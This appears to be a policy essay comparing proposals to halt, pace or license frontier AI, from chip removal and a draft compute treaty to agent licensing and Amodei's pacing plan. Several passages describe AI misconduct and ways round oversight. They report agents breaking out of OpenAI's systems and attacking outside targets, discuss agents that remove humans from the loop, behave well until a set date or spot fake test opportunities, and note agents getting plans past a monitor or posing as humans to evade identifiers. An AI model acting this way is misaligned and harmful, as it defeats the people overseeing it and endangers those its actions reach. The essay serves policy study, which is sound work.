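Krueger's plan is vague about how to remove the chips. One reader asked whether he meant to close TSMC entirely, and pointed out that shutting mines as well might end the production of anything that uses high-quality silicon. The question is fair because TSMC uses the same advanced methods to make AI chips and the processors in Apple's phones. Existing phones would keep working whatever happened to TSMC, but they would be harder to replace. If governments closed only the EUV lines, manufacturers could still build phones about as good as those of 2018, the last year before EUV chips reached the market. If they closed TSMC altogether,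 carmakers and hospitals would soon run short of chips too. Krueger probably means the narrower closure, which fits what he says about consumers.

He is also unclear about existing uses of AI. Small models would survive because they run on ordinary laptops. The services that hundreds of millions of people use run on the data-centre chips he wants to remove, so most would stop. This goes further than a halt to building more capable AI, because such a halt could leave today's systems in use.

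### The "hardwired" pause

In November 2026 Krueger proposed a milder version, based on a paper he wrote with a team of 26 researchers. Factories would stop making chips that can train models and would instead make "inference-only" chips, which can only run models approved for them. (Inference means running a trained model.) The new chips would gradually replace the existing stock. Krueger says this would make it possible to stop AI without trusting China or wrecking the American economy.

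Today's chips can do both training and inference because both consist mostly of the same arithmetic, the multiplication of large grids of numbers. In training, the chips also work backwards from each error and adjust the model's parameters to reduce it. A chip that could neither make those adjustments nor load unapproved parameters could still answer questions with an approved model, but it could not be used to train a better one, even if it were stolen or smuggled.

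This is a big change from the April plan. Factories would stay open and companies would keep the AI they already sell, so governments would find the deal much easier to accept. But agents would also stay, as they would under any halt that left existing models in use. Whoever decided which models to approve would have great power over the industry. People could also use approved models to look for better training methods, then test them on older chips that the authorities had missed.

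### Let it rip, lock it down, or remove the hardware

Krueger defends removal by comparing it with two other futures. In the one he calls "let it rip", people use AI as much as they like and hand over their decisions to it, hoping that the systems are aligned well enough and that competing interests balance out. In "lock it down", the government watches what everyone does with every computer. He told Mattila that this would dangerously concentrate power, and that past attempts at such control have all been imperfect. He wants to avoid both futures by removing advanced AI and the means of making it. He was frustrated that *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary, gave viewers only those two options.

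He also thinks a world without a plan would move towards the lockdown. If dangerous AI gradually became cheaper, governments would tighten surveillance at the same pace. If a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl came first, they might panic and bomb one another's data centres, perhaps starting a world war.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, describes a possibility outside the three futures. Governments would gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, fit hardware that detects forbidden training, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would undermine the system. Existing models could keep running. Inspectors would watch a limited number of industrial buildings, not everyone's laptop. Licensing large developers and Krueger's own inference-only chips are two more possibilities.

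A good reason to remove the chips rather than guard them is that a country could expel the inspectors and use a monitored data centre for forbidden training almost at once. The case for removal needs a reason like this, because it can't rest on the claim that every alternative ends in chaos or a police state. Scher and colleagues, who would keep the chips, acknowledge this weakness in guarding them. They estimate that if governments had decommissioned the chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others much longer to intervene. They chose to keep the hardware because they wanted a plan that governments might accept and that preserved the safe uses of existing AI.

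Removing the chips might also lead to the surveillance it is supposed to avoid. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing, and if that continued for long enough, ordinary computers would be able to train dangerous ones. Krueger's April plan would slow this research, since testing a new method takes chips, but it doesn't prohibit it. Without such a rule, a government might eventually face the same choice between monitoring people's computers and leaving them alone.

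### Other calls for a halt

The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 1,000 scientists and industry figures, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked AI laboratories to pause immediately for at least six months, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). They wanted the laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. No leading laboratory paused and no government stepped in. The signatories hoped that developers would use the time to agree on shared safety rules, but the six months could have passed without anyone learning how to make more powerful systems safe.

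In October 2025 Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and many others called instead for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). Tying the end of the ban to what people have learned is better than setting a fixed period. The weakness is that companies could keep building more capable models until they were about to reach superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities.

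#### Sanders's two bills

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed two laws. The bill that he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026 would stop the construction of new AI data centres. It covers facilities that develop or run AI at scale, and any with a peak load above 20 megawatts that use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. Construction could resume once Congress had passed laws to make AI safe, share the gains with workers and protect electricity prices and the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar safeguards. The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

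This bill would let existing data centres go on training new models, so it would slow AI without stopping it. Krueger considers it insufficient for that reason, though he finds the politics encouraging. He reports that 40 of the 41 ballot measures on data centres in November 2026 went against the industry, and says voters were asking for a pause on AI itself. The ballot results alone can't show that, because people may vote against a data centre just to keep their electricity bills down. He also cites polls showing support for a pause, which are better evidence.

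The bill Sanders unveiled in September with Representative Greg Casar is much closer to what Krueger wants. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders calls a "corporate death penalty" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

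*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. By late 2026 the strongest models on sale arguably did that already. The bill also bans "precursor" abilities such as deceiving people, and existing models can produce deceptive text. Read literally, the permanent ban might cover ordinary products, though Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. The bill has little chance of passing soon in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that its sponsors were still promoting it at the start of December.

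#### A draft treaty with numbers

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. They avoid having to recognise superintelligence by regulating things that inspectors can measure. Their main unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication, and they count all the operations that go into training a model:

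- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train freely.

By outside estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about twenty times as much computing as the treaty's upper limit, so the treaty would stop new training well below the level at which the 2023 signatories wanted to pause. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and would also have been illegal to train. People could still use both models, because the limits apply only to new training.

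People could evade a limit on training by training in secret, so the treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored buildings. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs 1,000 to 2,000 trillion operations a second, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, and developers usually get about half of that or a little less. Sixteen running day and night would therefore need two to five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins, but only one to three weeks to reach 10^22, where training begins to need approval. The chip limit would make it very slow to break the ban in secret, but would do little to stop secret training of models that only need approval.

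This protection would soon weaken if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and the 16 chips could train it within weeks. A single discovery can also cut the requirement sharply. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of seven. The treaty would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines the inspections, while allowing specialised work such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research, few enough for governments to track through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence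 work.

To find the chips, governments would trace sales, require owners to report what they have, look for unusual electricity use and inspect suspicious sites. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, though tamper-resistant monitors built into the hardware might later replace some inspections. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and members would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions before taking stronger measures. Whether such a treaty would hold is uncertain, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it did not exist when they wrote. They also list the treaty's drawbacks, including the loss of beneficial AI, the end of America's lead and some risk of authoritarian abuse.

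The treaty assumes that the AI already in use is not catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues made that assumption in November 2025 but warned that delay could undermine it. *The Closing Window* still made it in August 2026, but added that if dangerous models did appear, inspectors would also have to monitor their use, even on small clusters. By then agents had broken out of OpenAI's systems and hacked other companies, which made the assumption harder to defend.

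| Proposal | What it would stop | When it would start | How long it would last | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At once, by agreement among laboratories or by government order | At least six months | The passage of time |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | When governments adopt it | No fixed limit | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
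| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, March 2026 | New US data centres for AI, and some hardware exports | When it becomes law | No fixed limit | Laws on safety, workers, electricity prices and the environment |
| Sanders and Casar bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development | When it becomes law | Permanent for superintelligence, temporary for the rest | For the temporary pause, a federal department with safety rules and a review process |
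| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research towards superintelligence | When the US, China and others join | Possibly decades | Years of success in alignment research, agreed methods, controls on misuse and a monitored global project |
| Krueger's removal plan, April 2026 | Production and use of advanced AI chips | As soon as governments agree | No fixed limit | Answers to the technical and social questions |

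Krueger's condition for ending the halt is the least definite in the table. He told Mattila that people should use the time to work out the technical and social questions "to our satisfaction", without saying who would judge. Removing the hardware would also make the technical questions harder to answer. Alignment researchers learn a great deal by experimenting on large models, and under the draft treaty, or with inference-only chips, they could still study existing ones. If governments scrapped the data centres, researchers would have only theory and models small enough to run on a laptop, and it might take much longer before anyone could safely lift the ban.

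## Proposals to restrict agents or slow development without a halt

Many people who take the danger from agents seriously favor less drastic measures than closing chip factories. Some would restrict agents but let developers keep training better models, while others would slow training but leave people fairly free to use the resulting models.

The proposals about agents are easier to compare when applied to one product. Suppose a software company sells an agent that pays invoices. It reads the bills in a customer's inbox, checks each one against the customer's orders, and sends the money from the customer's bank account. This saves a bookkeeper hours of dull work, but the agent might pay a thief who sends a good forgery.

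### A stated purpose

The milder measures Krueger suggested in the Guardian would all apply to the company that sells the agent, which would have to limit the agent's purpose, give evidence that it is fit for that purpose and provide overall usage figures.

Testers can gather the required evidence if an agent has a narrow purpose. For an agent that checks invoices, they can collect 10,000 old invoices, add some forgeries and count the agent's mistakes. They can't test a general assistant this way, because nobody can list everything that people will ask of it. The rule would therefore restrict the most popular products most, and their makers would be tempted to declare a purpose as broad as "office work". The rule would achieve little unless a regulator could reject such broad purposes.

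If a third of customers used the invoice agent to trade shares, the usage figures would show it without revealing anyone's accounts. The figures would not expose a lone customer who used the agent for fraud. They also would not cover someone who downloads an open-weight model and writes a scaffold at home, because no seller would file a report.

### Agents that nobody can safely test

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024), Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two colleagues would go further for "long-term planning agents". These agents choose whichever plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. An agent told to maximise a firm's profits over ten years would qualify, but the invoice agent hardly does, since it deals with one bill at a time.

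Cohen and colleagues worry that a long-term planning agent's best plan may include preventing people from interfering with it. A sufficiently capable agent could "take humans out of the loop, if it has the opportunity", according to a passage quoted in Osogami's *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025). Testing for this tendency is difficult because giving the agent a real opportunity to take control may itself cause the disaster, while a clever agent may recognise a fake opportunity and behave well. Cohen and colleagues conclude that regulators should not permit anyone to develop a long-term planning agent that is capable enough to be dangerous. The proposal amounts to a halt for that type of system, though developers could go on building everything else.

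Cohen and colleagues would judge a system by the resources used to train it, because a regulator who must decide before the agent exists cannot observe its behaviour. They would treat the system as dangerous if those resources might be enough to make it so. Regulators can estimate one such resource, computing, quite easily. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Osogami applies it to Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and gets about 4 × 10^25 operations.

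But he objects that Cohen and colleagues never say how much is enough, and that training is the wrong thing to measure for agents. Much of an agent's ability to plan comes from computation it does after training, when it is in use. A scaffold can have a modest model draft a hundred plans, compare them and pursue the best, and none of that computation would count towards a limit on training.

Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, thinks that counting the computing used to run an agent as well as to train it would fail too. An agent can store the results of one run and draw on them in the next, so it is unclear where a run begins and ends. Several people can also run the same agent at once without knowing of each other, which raises the chance that one copy will find a dangerous shortcut. And if an agent keeps learning as it works, training can no longer be separated from use.

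### Limits on what an agent does alone

Osogami would instead limit the number of actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement, and raise the limit step by step as experience accumulates. Suppose experience has shown that runs of up to 19 actions carry a very low risk. A run of 20 is not much different, so its risk is probably low, and regulators can allow it. Once there is enough experience to show that the risk of 20 is also very low, they can allow 21. They would forbid a jump from 20 to a million because nobody has experience to support it.

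This rule is attractive because it requires a regulator to know very little. Earlier researchers tried to limit an agent's impact by measuring how it changed its surroundings, which works in a simple simulated world but not on the internet, where nobody can observe everything that changes. Counting actions is easier than measuring their effects. The invoice agent's scaffold carries out every tool call, so it can count the calls and stop the agent at the limit until a bookkeeper has looked at the work.

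The rule rests on the doubtful assumption that no single action does much harm, because developers will have noticed and removed the harmful ones. One call can delete 300 emails, and one payment can empty an account, so regulators would also need to cap what a single action may do. A company could get around the limit on the number of actions by packing fifty operations into one tool, or by ending each run at the limit and starting a new agent with the old one's notes.

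The rule is also better suited to agents that cause harm by mistake than to agents that plan harm and wait for an opportunity, because experience is weak evidence about the second kind. Osogami himself mentions agents that might behave harmlessly until a set date, and a thousand good runs before that date would not show how they behave after it.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face rank systems by the control that people give up. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between branches of the program, decides which tools to call, and decides whether to carry on, as in the invoice agent. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code beyond any limits that people set in advance. Mitchell and her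 colleagues argue that the risks to people grow with each level and that nobody should build systems at the highest one.

One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people who checked other systems found there was none. It supports keeping a person involved in any decision that could start a nuclear war. The example is less persuasive about everyday software, where checking may be more trouble than a mistake.

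Their line has also become hard to apply. Programming agents such as Claude Code routinely write and run new code, usually within limits that their users set. If any limit keeps an agent off the top level, a developer can comply by setting a very loose one, but if only strict limits count, the proposal would ban some of the most widely used agents.

### Knowing which agent did what

People who receive an email or a payment request from an AI agent often can't tell that an agent sent it. Alan Chan, Krueger and ten colleagues address this problem in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), which examines three measures: identifiers that let others recognize an agent, real-time monitoring of its activity, and logs that investigators can read afterwards.

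For the invoice agent, each payment request would carry the identifier, so the bank could see which product sent it and who was responsible. If one copy began paying a thief, the bank could block the other copies until the seller had found the fault. The log would show whether the agent had misread the bill or the customer had switched off a check. These measures would not prevent the first bad payment but may prevent many later ones.

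A dishonest operator would leave the identifier off and have the agent use the bank's website like a human customer. Identifiers therefore work only if banks and other services can recognise an unidentified agent, or if they refuse anyone who doesn't prove they are human. Logs also reduce privacy, since the invoice agent's logs would record almost everything the customer buys. Chan and colleagues recognise that whoever holds such records gains power over the people in them.

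| Proposal | What it restricts | Who must do what | What leads to a refusal | An easy way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger's milder measures | AI products on sale | The developer declares a purpose, proves fitness and reports total use | A vague purpose or missing evidence | Run an open-weight model at home |
| Cohen and colleagues | Long-term planning agents | The developer gets permission before building | Enough training resources to make the agent dangerous | Add the planning ability after training |
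| Osogami | Runs of unsupervised actions | The operator stops the agent at the limit for a check | A run longer than experience supports | Bundle actions together or restart the agent |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Agents that run new code beyond set limits | Developers refrain from building them | The absence of limits set by people | Set very loose limits |
| Chan and colleagues, 2024 | Agents' dealings with other services | The operator attaches an identifier and keeps logs | A missing identifier | Have the agent pose as a person |

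### How a licence would work

A licence could combine these ideas. The invoice company would first apply to an agency, stating the agent's purpose, such as paying bills of up to $5,000 from suppliers the customer has already approved. The company would also name the underlying model, list the agent's tools, describe the checks in the scaffold and provide its test results.

The agency's own testers would then try to make the agent fail. They might hide a notice in an invoice that the supplier has a new bank account, to see whether the agent sends money there. The agency could refuse a licence because the agent paid too many forged invoices, because the tests did not cover the stated purpose, or because the agent had a tool it didn't need, such as one for opening new accounts. The company could fix the fault and apply again.

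A successful application would probably lead to a licence with conditions. A person would have to approve every new supplier, and the agent would have to stop after fifty actions. The bank would enforce the $5,000 limit, so that a mistake by the model could not breach it. The company would have to attach an identifier to every payment, keep logs for a year and report total use every three months.

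If the company wants to switch to a newer model, the agency's test results for the old one may not apply. The new model may miss forgeries that the old one caught, even if it does better on average. A full set of new tests would be safest, but developers release models every few months, and an agency that took six months over each application would always be licensing obsolete products. The agency could allow a shorter test for small updates, but companies would then have a reason to describe every update as small.

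Suppose a customer later loses $40,000 in eight payments to a forger. The company reports the loss, the agency suspends the licence, and banks stop accepting the agent's identifier while investigators read the logs. If the customer had found a way to turn off approval for new suppliers, the agency might restore the licence once the company locked that setting. If the company had known about earlier losses and hidden them, the agency could revoke the licence permanently, subject to an appeal.

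Revoking a licence works here because the agent needs a bank, and regulators already oversee banks. It would work for the same reason on agents that order medicines or control a power station. But an agent that breaks into other people's computers needs only a model, a server and an internet connection, and an operator willing to break the law would not apply for a licence. Licensing is therefore more effective for ordinary commercial agents than for the ones that worry Krueger most, unless it also covers the frontier models that agents run on.

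For a frontier model, the agency would have to judge a system with no limited purpose, which its developer may want to train before anyone knows what it can do. The bill by Sanders and Casar would require approval at that stage. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a proposal in June 2026 for laws on testing frontier models, and he wants the government to be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A power to block is looser than a licensing requirement because developers can go ahead without waiting for approval, unless the agency stops them.

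The difference between a power to license and a veto matters most when the agency is slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a day to say hello. A slow agency would hold up safe models if each one needed a license, and would let dangerous ones through if it had only a veto.

### AI that answers but does not act

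Bengio has also proposed building a different kind of AI, which he and his colleagues call Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would have no goals in the world and would only explain and predict.

The Scientist AI design has two parts. One produces theories that might explain the available data. The other uses those theories to answer questions, giving each answer as a probability. If two theories fit the evidence equally well but predict different outcomes, the answer should reflect both, so the system would be less likely to state a guess with confidence. Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, and people write to persuade, flatter and deceive as well as to inform. A Scientist AI would try to explain why somebody wrote a sentence, without assuming that the sentence was true.

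Bengio and colleagues suggest using it for scientific research, working out how to build safer AI, and guarding agents. Before the invoice agent made a payment, the guard would estimate the probability that the payment would cause serious harm, and block it if that probability was above a set limit. The guard would have to understand the situation at least as well as the agent, or a capable agent could get a harmful plan past it. The guard would have some advantage if checking one proposed action is easier than finding a good one.

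Scientist AI is a research programme rather than a rule, so no regulator would have to grant or refuse anything. That is also its main limitation. Anyone who had a very good Scientist AI could ask it which action was most likely to make them rich, carry out the answer, and ask again. A simple scaffold could automate these steps, which would make the system an agent. Customers also pay for agents because they act. Scientist AI might make agents safer to use, but somebody would still have to stop people from using agents without that safeguard or turning Scientist AI itself into an agent.

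### Asking for the means to slow down

Most proposals to slow frontier development come from people inside the AI companies, and most concern recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If each model speeds up work on the next, progress may become too fast for anyone to check the results.

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a post by Jack Clark, one of its founders, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute. They wrote that the world would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development and called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments do it together, as Quartz (2026) reported. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic promised that its institute would study the question and "take actions", which it did not name, to help build the systems for a credible slowdown. Anthropic did not promise to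 slow down. OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately decide the rules.

AI company employees took up the idea that summer, after an OpenAI agent had broken out and hacked another company. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and the number of signatories passed 1,200 the next day. They asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), because society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted by CTV News).

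The letter doesn't commit its signatories to anything, including slowing their own work or refusing a dangerous project. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they don't call for a stop or a pause. They want the government to help prepare ways to slow or stop AI development, such as inspection methods and a treaty, but they leave open when anyone should use them. Starting early makes sense because these measures would take a long time to prepare and would be useless if they arrived after the emergency. But a person could sign the letter while hoping they would never be needed.

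That may help explain why so many senior people signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist. Sam Altman told reporters that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI with the White House and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This makes the letter weaker evidence of an employee revolt than it might seem, and better evidence that the companies wanted the government involved.

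Most employees did not sign. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reprints a count from the first evening that compares the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff. The count is weak evidence of what the others thought, since it covers only a day and many of them would have had reasons to keep quiet.

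The employees were asking the government to act, but some politicians wanted the companies to move first. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI told the companies to establish a pacing agreement among themselves immediately. They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

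### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei opposed a pause in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) recalls that the models of that time could not act coherently or deceive anyone very well, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now favours slowing down, because current models show some of the dangerous behaviour and researchers can learn from them. He thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

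Amodei gives two reasons for urgency. AI had begun to speed up AI research dramatically that summer, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. No one was hurt, but he fears that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over a large part of the internet's computers.

Amodei is explicit that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan has three steps:

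1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that the evaluators can check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the companies train their models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can check that everyone complies.

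Of the three steps, Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, and it had started working with some by November. Evaluators can check promises to slow down, but they don't slow development themselves, and such promises depended on the other two steps. Amodei notes that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products. He wants the government's help with that.

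Altman and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, both backed the essay within two days (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Such support makes it harder for these companies to oppose a law later, but it did not oblige any of them to delay a model.

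In a sequel published on 30 November, Amodei called for legislation that includes risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He wants the government to be able to block a model's release, and even its training or its use inside the company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He would also let states pass stronger laws and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

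Under the speed limit, a company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would initially be 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it. Anthropic said it would voluntarily begin with 14 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. These are the first measures in the series of statements that delay a company's work.

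OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed setting limits on the models themselves. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Pachocki suggested that companies adopt "common limits" and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One of the measures would be pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a test text, so a lower loss means better prediction. A model that gave each correct token a probability of one in ten was as uncertain as somebody choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

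Loss is a good unit for a limit because it is a single number that falls fairly steadily as models improve. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, likes it as a research tool but says it doesn't depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stop at the agreed loss and then make its model much more capable, so a limit on loss would also need tests of the finished model.

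### How much time pacing would buy

The delay caused by a waiting period depends on how much the new model would speed up research. Suppose a new model would let a company's researchers work twice as fast as the old one, and the law requires them to wait 75 days before using it. In those 75 days they do work that would have taken 37.5 days with the new model, so they lose 37.5 days. If the new model made them only 10 percent faster, they would lose about a week. In general, a wait of *W* days for a model that multiplies the speed of research by *s* delays research by *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

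Under the formula, the rule seems well designed in one way, because the loss is greatest when self-improvement is fastest. But the loss can never exceed the length of the wait, however dangerous the new model is. A company could also improve its model in many small steps and argue that none was significant enough to trigger the wait.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote *AI 2027*, has estimated the effect with a more detailed model of AI progress. The results appear in Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements:

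| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in training sets back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, or perhaps slightly more, because the company continues its research during the delay and then trains with better methods. All these numbers are highly uncertain medians, and they depend on Lifland's expectation that AI will soon speed up research enormously. If he is wrong, the delays would be different, but there would also be less need for them.

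Amodei wanted an extra year or two. On these estimates, the waiting period he recommends for the law would add less than half a year, and the one Anthropic has adopted would add a few weeks. The rest of the extra time would have to come from the agency's power to lengthen the wait or block models until safety caught up. To block a model, someone must judge whether it is safe enough, and Lifland thinks disputes about that are unavoidable given the current state of the science. He prefers to cap the computing power companies may use for AI research, which an inspector can measure without judging whether a model is safe.

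### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, proposes an international effort to hold off superintelligence until about 2040. The group's later post on what the United States could do alone, *How to pace the US frontier*, defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of ability appears, so a delay of fourteen years counts as pacing, as does one of fourteen days.

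The group wants such a long delay because it doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence. Amodei hopes that AI will speed up the safety work, but Lifland calls the companies' plans for this "nebulous". He argues that the delay also has to be international. The American lead over China is much shorter than the time required, so if the United States slowed down alone for many years, China would overtake it.

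Lifland describes a plan in which the United States would first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it was serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international deal, either Plan A or the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind, and try to slow China by other means.

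The AI Futures Project's strategy for slowing down begins with a temporary halt, which brings it much closer to Krueger than to Amodei. However, its plan would let AI development continue under a deal, while Krueger would remove the hardware. The plan commits nobody to anything so far, because the group runs neither a company nor a government.

### Krueger's reply

Krueger thought Amodei's September plan did not go far or fast enough. "We need to stop building more powerful AI now," he told Vennavally-Rao. He also disagreed with various details of the plan.

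He appears to have been right about the pace. By early December the only firm commitments were some evaluators, a two-week wait and a six-week delay, all from one company. A stronger version of Amodei's plan might be sufficient if a safe method for building superintelligence is a year or two away, as he hopes. If it is ten years away, or if people would lose power to AI even when it obeyed them, slower progress would only delay the same outcome.

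In Fortune in March, Krueger had already made a more specific demand of Anthropic, asking it to commit to stop if others did. He also accused it of promoting a misleading "race to the top", Amodei's phrase for the idea that a leading company's example can pull its rivals towards safer practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei defends the idea by describing how other companies copy a safety practice once Anthropic has used it to recruit staff. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concludes that this is a bad trade-off if the practices at the "top" are still far from adequate.

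A promise to stop if others did would require nothing of Anthropic until its rivals had made the same promise, and it would make it easier for them to do so. Amodei maintains that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he ever ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. The conditional promise would meet his worry about authoritarian states, because China would have to stop as well. It would also apply only once the others had shown that stopping was feasible. The two men would still disagree about whether the benefits can wait, and whether anyone yet has good enough reason to believe that AI this powerful can be safe.

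## The case against halting or strict licensing

Amodei opposes a halt but would let the government block a dangerous model. Other critics think even that gives officials too much power, or guards against the wrong danger. They range from free-market conservatives to campaigners who want much tighter rules for AI companies, so they would not all support the same law.

### Who has to prove what

Henri Mattila went into his interviews with Krueger sceptical of both doomsday scenarios and political overreach. He supports strict international controls on nuclear weapons but sees no such obvious threat in more intelligent software. He accepts that a catastrophe is possible, but nobody has yet shown him how it would happen. He argues that when basic freedoms are at stake, those who want to intervene must show that an apocalypse is "plausible rather than merely imaginable".

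This principle is reasonable because people can imagine a disaster from almost any new technology, and a government that could act on imagination alone could ban almost anything. American law also tends to support Mattila's position. In *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, Krueger concedes that US courts don't like to speculate about what might kill people and prefer to stop people from repeating what has already killed someone.

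Krueger told Mattila that "we do not actually know" what the path to extinction would be. His post *Stop AI Now* explains why he thinks it is unreasonable to expect a detailed one. Someone who plays chess against a much better player can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it, because the better player also foresees every danger the weaker one foresees. But the comparison assumes that AI will be people's opponent, and much of Mattila's doubt is about that assumption. Krueger says that a system trained only on chess is probably safe, however well it plays.

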